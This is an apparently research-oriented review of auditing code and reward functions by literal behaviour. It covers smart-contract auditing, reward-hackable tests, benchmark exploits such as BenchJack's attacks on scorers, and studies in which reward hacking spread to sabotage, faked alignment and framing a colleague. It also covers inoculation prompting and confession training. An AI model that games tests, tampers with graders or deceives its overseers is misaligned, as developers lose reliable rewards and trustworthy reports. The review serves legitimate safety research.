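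Its developers arrived at these steps by repeatedly revising a simple three-step procedure, without retraining the model. They allowed revisions to change how the system audited but not to specify which bugs it should look for. On 13 projects not used in the revisions, average recall for flaws rated medium or above rose from 28.6% to 70.3%. So a model that misses a flaw may still be able to identify it if the procedure makes it look at the right code and do the calculation.

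### When somebody states the property

In detection, an auditor has to think of what might be wrong and work out what the code does. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) removed the first task by giving GPT-5 a contract and a property in plain English, such as that the customers' credits never add up to more than the contract's balance. The model had to decide whether the property always held and, if not, describe a case that broke it.

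The 667 tasks covered five kinds of contract, in versions with subtle faults or other changes in behaviour. Average length ranged from 28 to 303 lines, depending on the kind. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and the older GPT-4 63%. The researchers also read 273 explanations that accompanied correct GPT-5 answers, and 271 contained no logical error, although some left out a necessary step or assumption. This is strong evidence that a 2025 model could already follow short contracts when it had a definite claim to check.

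The Certora Prover was right on 77% of the 494 tasks it could express, and GPT-5 was right on 91% of them. Certora is a formal prover, which translates a contract and a property into logic and searches for a violation. It may reject a true property because it considers situations that the contract can never reach. Its score also depends on how well the researchers translated each property into its language. GPT-5's answers aren't proofs, so they aren't guaranteed to be right.

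Bartoletti and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the English properties from Certora's published audits of two projects, Safe and infiniFi. In 12 cases, GPT-5 and the prover disagreed because the English property differed from the formal one. One pair differed only in whether it allowed two amounts to be equal. Other formal versions assumed that an operation would succeed, an assumption the English versions did not mention.

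In six more cases, the prover had checked a modified contract with one feature turned off, which the audit report hadn't mentioned. The violations GPT-5 found were real in the original contract. When the researchers added the missing assumptions to the English properties, GPT-5 agreed with the prover.

The prover had therefore checked a different property from the one stated in the report. A client who read only the English would have believed something untrue about the contract. GPT-5 took the English property literally and compared it with the code, which exposed errors in the specification and in the choice of what to check.

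GPT-5's mistakes included four calculation errors with numbers in scientific notation and three missed violations, one involving rounding. The researchers couldn't give an accuracy figure for these audits because the contracts run to thousands of lines and nobody knows the correct answer for every property.

### Borrowing rules from similar contracts

Most contracts come without a list of properties, and few have a public standard like the one SPECA used to audit Ethereum clients. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the unwritten rules from contracts that have long been heavily used. It uses a language model to list the checks that each function in 43,749 of these contracts makes before it acts. To audit a new function, LogicScan retrieves up to five similar ones, keeps the checks that most of them share, and asks a model whether the new function is missing any.

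The main example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in 2023. One of its functions let users give away their savings without checking that they could still cover their debts. The function did check that users owned what they were giving away, so it might have looked sound by itself. A comparable contract checked the user's debts before any withdrawal.

LogicScan found 66 of 70 faulty functions in contracts that attackers had exploited, with 19 false positives. GPT-5.2 without LogicScan's comparison produced 192 false positives. LogicScan also found 111 of 134 faulty functions in contracts from audit contests, where about two thirds of its reports were correct.

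Across both sets, it made 75 false reports, 38 of which flagged legitimate design differences. For example, most similar contracts stopped users from authorizing themselves to spend their own money, but one allowed it. Common practice is useful evidence of what a developer probably wanted, but it doesn't prove that a developer who did something else made a mistake.

LogicScan also groups contracts by name, so it compares a "Vault" with other vaults. A misleading name could therefore lead it to apply the wrong rules, even if the model reads the code correctly. The researchers expect a majority vote among similar functions to limit the effect of an occasional wrong label.

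### Contracts and statutes written in words

People also look for loopholes in legal contracts and statutes, but there is much less evidence about how well models find them. Published legal tests for language models mostly cover interpreting clauses and applying rules to facts. There seems to be no established test in which a model has to find a loophole and its answer is checked against a known one.

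Literal meaning is also less decisive in law than in code, because a court can consider a text's purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had followed the steps that US tax law set out for reorganising a company, which would have lowered her tax. A computer running those rules as code would have accepted this, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because the reorganisation had no business purpose and was not the kind of transaction the law meant.

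Judges disagree about how far a contract's purpose can override its wording, but they often follow the wording when it is clear. Courts can also correct a written contract that fails to record what both sides agreed. A model that reads literally might still help a lawyer by listing what the words appear to permit. Whether a loophole would work depends on how a court would interpret the wording, and nobody can test that in advance by running the contract like code.

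## Can models find the flaws in reward code, and does that training make them exploit flaws?

Reward code works more like a smart contract than a statute, because no court considers its author's intent. During training, software runs the tests on a model's answer, converts the result into a score, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that this reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the tests, whether or not it solves the task.

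Suppose a task asks for a leap-year function and states the whole rule, but the tests try only 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function passes, but so do one that checks only for divisibility by 4 and one that just stores the three expected answers, so all three earn the same reward. An auditor who reads the tests literally can see that they accept any program that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for 2023, and can then look for incorrect programs that do so. Adding 1900 to the tests would catch the function that checks only for divisibility by 4, but a program that stores answers could store that one too.

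An auditor who reads only the tests will miss flaws elsewhere in the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes scoring rules that give points for the wrong thing, as the bicycle reward did, from environments that let a model get around a sensible rule. For example, many coding tasks start from a copy of a real project as it was just before someone fixed a bug. If the copy still contains traces of later changes, a model can look up the fix instead of working it out.

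### How often do tests accept a wrong fix?

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested whether a model could find flaws in the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix (the known correct change), and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

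A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix, first using a text comparison to remove copies. For the remaining patches, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix on some input.

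| Attacking model | Saw part of the reference fix? | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches plainly cheated by behaving correctly only when they detected a test or recognised the exact values the tests used. Others were more debatable, such as a fix that covered a narrower range of inputs than the reference. Two good programmers can handle an unusual input differently, so a different result doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. The last column is stricter because it counts only differences on cases that the bug report describes.

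Every row used the same tests, so the rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, and a low rate may only mean the attacker was weak. The 57.8% rate is a poor estimate of what would happen in training, where a model would not see part of the answer; the 32.0% rate is closer. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so these rates may not hold for the other ten.

When Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown the reference fix, it often wrote the correct fix despite being told not to. Of its 91 passing "exploits", 28 (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it had seen part of the fix. Many fixes are a few lines long, so the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the fix itself. The model labelled one of its supposed exploits "minimal true fix". It may also have remembered some published fixes from training.

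An auditor that counted every passing patch as an exploit would therefore have reported many faults that weren't there. Rajan made this mistake in the first version, which put Sonnet 4's rate too high, at 28.6%, because on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the only passing patches were the correct fix.

### Wrong fixes that models learned from

A flaw that an attacker can find may never matter in practice, so Rajan also examined data that developers had already used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 records of agents repairing software. Its developers kept each record because the final patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

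Rajan ran 873 patches alongside the reference fixes, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case the task described. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (including differences in the order or formatting of results) and 18 unclear. By that count, 6.9% of the 873 patches were wrong, though the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the verdicts of two model reviewers are combined. No person checked the verdicts. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference fix did, so the reference fixes are not fully reliable either.

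The same method found that 5.4% of the fixes in a second training set, R2E-Gym, were wrong, as were 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's newer Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are much lower than the attack rates, as expected, because these agents were mostly trying to solve the task.

Counts of cheating by leading models depend even more on who decides what counts as cheating. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from a public leaderboard, DeepSWE, with the reference solutions and found that 542 patches gave a different answer on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers both judged 47 of those wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the total. TestJack, another audit of DeepSWE, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. It used different models, attempts and rules for confirming a fault, and Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, so the true rate could be anywhere in a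 wide range.

Rajan doesn't claim that wrong fixes make a model worse at programming. The paper cites an experiment in which Zhang planned the analysis in advance and trained models with and without leaky tests. Their performance on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The programming tasks were short and simple, and the experiment measured skill rather than willingness to cheat.

### Tests and judges written by models

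When an auditor finds a weak test, adding a stronger one can make a model in training lose reward for correct solutions. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests that the exploits would fail, and ran each new test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix.

Some of the tests had simple programming mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place. Others checked for the wrong behaviour. For example, one test required a function to decode special characters in web text when it was meant to encode them.

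Other models make this kind of mistake too. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that 14% to 22% of the tests from four 2025 models asserted behaviour that the models had invented. Giving the models the documentation instead of the code did not clearly help.

Rajan discarded the tests that rejected the reference fix and used a model to judge whether the remaining tests would block the exploits. Of the model's "yes" verdicts, 42 could be checked by running the tests, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong because the exploit still passed. The 38% covers only "yes" verdicts, so it is not the model's overall error rate.

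In a run without that filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one of those repairs. Eight tasks are too few to establish a general rate, but the gap is large enough to make judges a bad choice wherever somebody can run the code.

Model-written tests can still be useful if they are selected based on execution results. For each of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, Rajan later looked for a test that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong one. The procedure found one for 290 of them.

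Human repair doesn't remove every flaw either. SWE-bench Pro V2 came out after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found ways to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with wrong solutions, though it had only one or two attempts at each.

Rajan also tried a method that needs no language model. It takes correct scientific results, damages them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, and checks whether the grader still awards full marks. Five of 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. An AI agent given an hour per task had finished four of the five tasks that used these graders, but had not managed to cheat on any of them. Like fuzzing, this method shows what the grader does on unusual inputs without anyone having to guess the flaw in advance.

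### Attacks on the scoring itself

An agent that can interfere with the scoring can score well without a convincing patch. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an AI agent that audits benchmarks for flaws that make this possible. It works out how a benchmark calculates its score, looks for eight known kinds of flaw, and then tries to build a working exploit. These flaws include leaving answers where the agent being tested can reach them, running that agent and the scorer in the same environment, and trusting results that the agent's code can alter.

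BenchJack confirms an exploit by running it through the benchmark's official scoring procedure. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. Because the exploit doesn't try to solve the task, it deserves no points, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding whether a patch is wrong.

BenchJack achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. It also listed 219 flaws, but the evidence for these is weaker than for its ten working exploits, and some only make cheating easier and may be harmless on their own. An earlier Berkeley audit of 13 benchmarks reported 45 exploits, counting only those with a working demonstration. The audit's system also detected 50 out of 50 known problems, but the researchers had used those same problems to improve it, so this is weak evidence of how well it finds new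 ones.

Repairs stopped almost all of BenchJack's original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. Wang and colleagues put those four through three rounds of attack and repair, which brought the share below 10% on each and to zero on two. On the other benchmarks, the basic design was at fault. For example, an agent that runs in the same process as the scorer can usually get around a local repair.

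### Graders that have no rules to read

When the grader is a language model, an auditor can't tell what it will accept by reading its code. Some of these graders give full marks to an answer that is nearly empty or that merely claims to be correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that a developer who knows about such flaws still can't tell which ones a model in training will exploit. The paper describes a measure called exposure, taken from the grader and the model before training begins. In experiments with a small model and seven graders, exposure predicted which flaw the model would exploit first. If exposure also works for larger models, a developer could use it to decide which flaws to repair first.

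Reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict, can be even harder to audit. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained one on 1,000 pairs of answers to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. It then preferred the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of test pairs, most of them about other subjects, such as law and home safety. Its overall score on a standard test for reward models fell by only about five points, so an auditor who relied on that test could easily have judged the model sound.

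### Does practice at finding exploits make a model use them?

All these audits used general models with instructions. Training a model to find flaws in reward code might make it better at the job, but might also teach it to exploit them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment that bears on both possibilities. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker and one secure checker. An answer that passes a flawed checker but fails the secure one is probably an exploit, though a genuine attempt with a bug can produce the same result.

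Researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked to look for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in under 5%.

The two models therefore ended up with similar ability but differed greatly in how readily they used it. Qwen's result suggests that a model can practise finding exploits without using them in ordinary work, but GPT-OSS's result shows that developers can't count on this. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, though the two families had different earlier training, and Qwen models were also slow to learn reward hacking when EleutherAI trained them with reinforcement learning.

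The training also accounts for only part of the 35%, because it mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Only a few kinds of exploit appeared for the first time after training.

The main limitation for auditing is that every training example showed a model using an exploit. EleutherAI did not train a comparison model to describe the same flaws without exploiting them. The 25% figure is therefore evidence about training a model to cheat, and an auditor trained to describe flaws might behave quite differently.

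### Does reward hacking spread to other misconduct?

A model that cheats on tests would be a poor auditor of them, and it would be more dangerous if cheating led it to lie or sabotage as well. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking after removing any that contained harmful behaviour. Puri and Prakash report that GPT-4.1 still became more broadly misaligned. Some of the other models in the study did not.

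In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model first learned about possible exploits from its prompt or from documents written for the purpose. After it learned to use them, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. This evidence is worrying because the training resembled what companies do, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment with Anthropic's model and tasks.

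Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this result with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that the models reliably learned to hack but only sometimes misbehaved elsewhere. Much of the misconduct came from a single scenario, in which a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to gain influence. One small model did so in 65% of trials, while its average rate of misconduct across all the tests was 12.8%.

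In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks with flawed rewards, without telling them about the flaws. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on some new kinds of task. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But the training made essentially no difference to how the models did on Anthropic's six tests of broader misconduct.

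In the most recent replication, hacking did spread to other misconduct. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, and gave it hints about the available exploits. The model's misconduct on other tests rose only in runs where it learned to hack, and at about the same time as it learned.

No single explanation fits all of these results. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to connect it with a malicious character. But Jose and Stastny's main experiment used only hints, and the misconduct still spread. Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code, so neither model is immune to broad misalignment.

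Another possibility is that a model trained on a few simple exploits learns that it is a cheat, while one trained on many varied exploits learns only the exploits themselves. This explanation fits the two replications that used few exploits better than it fits Anthropic's study, whose training tasks were probably at least as varied as Yudelson and Ivanov's.

The published results may also be unrepresentative, since a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and were never published. On the available evidence, the spread does happen but is far from inevitable, and nobody can yet predict which models it will affect.

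### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case, or even ask it to do so. The model still learns the exploit, but as something it was allowed to do, which may weaken the link between the exploit and dishonesty.

In Anthropic's study, this was the most reliable method the researchers tried for stopping the spread. Jose and Stastny got a similar result, with their models misbehaving about as little as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. In their test, a small model showed the most misconduct on two scenarios after training with such prompts, though they later found that one of their training settings may have weakened the whole effect.

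Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploit-finding as a useful way for developers to discover and repair flaws, which is close to what one might want to teach an auditor. The model then described reward hacking approvingly, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. A model's statements about exploits may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior after further training.

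Inoculation prompting can also hide bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, with prompts that made it acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, sometimes even when the new prompt meant the opposite. Training a model on its own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced this effect but did not remove it. An auditor's instructions would probably mention exploits and flawed tests, so they might resemble the training prompt more than most requests do.

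Anthropic has already used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token, which developers delete before release so that users can't type it. In their reward-hacking test with a Qwen model, the English prompt or something close to it produced misaligned answers 14.7% of the time after an ordinary version of the method and 1.6% of the time after theirs. The behaviour was still in the model, though. In another of their tests, an automated search with access to the model's internals brought some of it back in two of three models.

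### Rewarding a report

An auditor should report a flaw without exploiting it. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to do this with reward code. The closest work rewards models for admitting misconduct afterwards.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method in which the model finishes a task, then writes a second answer, a confession, about any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Researchers quoted in a post by Willison (2026) explain that the model earns a reward for an honest confession and keeps any reward it gained by cheating, so it loses nothing by confessing.

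In one experiment, a model learned to fool the judge grading its main task by falsely stating how many words it had written. The judge became worse at noticing violations as training went on. OpenAI reports that the accuracy of the model's confessions meanwhile rose to nearly 100%, although the same weak model judged them. Checking a confession is easier than finding the misconduct without one. The method still rewards the cheating, so it exposes exploits but doesn't discourage them.

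Honesty learned on one subject may carry over to another. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit its factual mistakes. The model then tended to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, although the training had not covered them.

Two proposals go further and would reward a model for reporting flaws. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* suggests that an accepted report should earn slightly more than passing the test, and that developers should include some secure tasks to catch models that report every task. *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* would have developers repair each confirmed flaw and return the model to the corrected task. Both describe their ideas as untested. Some developers already use a separate agent to look for weaknesses in training tasks, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, but that doesn't teach the model being trained to report flaws.

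The main difficulty is checking the reports, as commenters on the second proposal point out. Training produces far too many attempts for people to review each one. If another model reviews them, its verdicts become reward code too, and the model in training may learn to write reports that fool the reviewer. One commenter suggests giving each report to a weaker model and running the tests to see whether that model's score rises, which would at least confirm that the exploit works.

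## What would literal-behaviour auditing add to scalable oversight?

Models now write more code, and make more attempts in training, than people can review. Literal-behaviour auditing could divide the work between a model, which reports what a system does, and a person, who decides whether that is acceptable. Someone who can't read Python can still object to a function after reading that it classifies 1900 as a leap year.

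Literal-behaviour auditing makes oversight easier only if the auditor's report is accurate, checking it takes less effort than reading the code, and people can judge the behaviour it describes.

Strong models describe short programs well but still make mistakes on long or misleadingly named ones. They can still be useful where nobody else reads the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some of the AI reviewers had opened a paper's code and found problems, including one case where the code contained nothing about the MRI reconstruction. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. These are selected comments, so they don't show how often the AI reviewers were right. Another scientist who agreed with a finding admitted they hadn't read all the code.

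Running code can settle a claim about a particular input in seconds, but people often run it without a particular claim to test. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of researchers' accounts described running AI-written code to see whether it finished without errors. Only 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. The faulty leap-year function would pass the most common check because it finishes without errors. A report that names the input 1900 and the function's result gives people a specific claim to test instead.

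The judgement is harder to delegate to a model. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw. Real proposals seldom come with an unflawed version for comparison, so the paper treats its results as optimistic.

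### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A model trained to report what a system does might learn a subtly different task. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the swap or tampering would happen.

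The obvious remedy is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training examples can cover only situations that people understand well enough to answer correctly. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these examples. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

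The simulator and the translator give the same answers in every situation that people understand, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that the data gives no reason to expect the translator, though they don't claim that training would always produce the simulator.

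A model that reads code could go wrong in the same way. If people label functions by reading them quickly, the model could learn either what the functions do or what a hasty reader thinks they do. The two agree for well-named, correct functions, but they differ for the faulty "isLeapYear", which returns "True" for the year 1900 when a hasty reader would say "False".

The analogy with the vault fails here because somebody can run the function and get "True", whereas nobody can check the vault's hard cases this way. Execution supplies correct labels even for cases that would fool a person, so a model that simulates the person loses points on them. Training on execution traces therefore avoids part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe.

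Literal-behaviour auditing avoids rewarding a model for saying what graders expect only when running the program can answer the question, as with "What does this return for 1900?" A run usually can't answer "What does this program do?" People or other models tend to score answers to questions like that, which again rewards a model for saying what they expect. Shen and colleagues, for example, scored summaries by their overlap with human-written ones.

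A run also reveals only what the test records. If a program controls a vault holding a diamond and the test saves the camera picture, a picture showing the diamond doesn't prove that it is there. More sensors would help, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor.

### CriticGPT and the value of a second reader

Research on model critics gives some idea of how much a model's account of code helps people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example, CriticGPT, which was developed at OpenAI from a GPT-4 model.

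To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

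CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with mistakes ChatGPT had made. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use. The raters could see a description of the known bug, so their preferences partly reflect whether a critique found it.

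CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. The edited reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. Auditing by literal behaviour would divide the work between model and human in roughly the same way.

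McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

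A less encouraging experiment from the same year measured how automated reviews affect human reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, mostly code-quality issues rather than outright bugs. The researchers asked each developer for three reviews: one unaided, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. The analysis covers 72 reviews because not every developer completed all three.

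| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete and correct review | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added few others. They mostly commented on the lines the review had flagged. Even the complete review saved no time (the differences were not statistically significant), because the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4 is an old model, but even a better model's correct comments take time to check.

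### Automated review in daily use

OpenAI's later reviewer was designed with that cost in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, suggest that a comment is worth making when this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right and saving an hour, while a false alarm wastes 30 minutes. If checking the comment takes 20 minutes, the expected gain is 36 − 20 − 12 = 4 minutes. If the comment includes an input that demonstrates the fault, and checking takes only 5 minutes, the gain rises to 19 minutes. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why runnable evidence may matter more than a small improvement in accuracy.

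OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall from its code reviewer to get fewer false alarms. Letting the reviewer search the whole codebase and run code also helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the edited lines. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

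The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. This is weak evidence, because the figures don't include faults that both the reviewer and the programmer missed. In another test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, but when its computation was cut, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on code written by people.

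Other tools have done worse on a similar measure. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Adoption isn't the same as correctness, partly because a correct comment can look wrong. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several comments that seemed mistaken until an hour of investigation showed the reviewer was right.

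### Evidence or a verdict?

Code reviewers usually give a verdict along with their reasons. The most relevant test of omitting the verdict comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. A second model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of people saw different parts of this output.

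People who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate when the model's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the model was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided when it was wrong, and these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

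This supports giving people evidence and leaving the verdict to them, though a quotation from a website is not quite the same as a description of what code does. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

People also struggle to correct a model on subjects they don't know. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language after questioning a model that was right 75% of the time. They scored 71%, better than they had done alone but worse than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall. In a second experiment,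 people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Literal reports about code have an advantage here because a person can test a claimed output without knowing the subject. Easy tests may also make people more careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which easier checking led people to engage more with a task instead of just accepting the AI's answer. No published experiment appears to have compared giving code reviewers literal reports with giving them verdicts.

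### When reward rises and correctness falls

Oversight during training has to work at a larger scale, with software checking nearly every answer. Two papers from autumn 2026 study what happens when this software, called the verifier, accepts some wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes mathematically how training can then make a model worse while its reward improves.

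Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of the total. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 40% to 30%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. Wrong answers can reinforce themselves, because the larger their share of the rewarded answers, the more they influence the next update. Training that favours correct answers over rejected ones may happen to favour the wrong accepted ones even more, or it may have the opposite effect. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start,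 rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. The record, which includes every question, answer and verdict as well as the model's internal settings, would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The proof allows any definition of correctness consistent with the verifier's verdicts. An auditor who knows what the task was meant to achieve can rule out some of these definitions, but that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

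The researchers tested the theory on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. By the end of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

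The remedy was to audit some accepted answers for true correctness. The training software then pushed the model away from answers that failed the audit, and adjusted this push so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a random quarter were. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits are accurate. Its main guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every wrong answer the model produces.

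### Spending strong checks where cheating pays

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask which answers to audit when running a reliable check on all of them would take too many resources. They train with GRPO, a common method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how each scores relative to the others.

A passing answer therefore earns more credit when few others pass. In one common version of the method, if k of K answers pass and the rest fail in the ordinary way, each pass receives a push of

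√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

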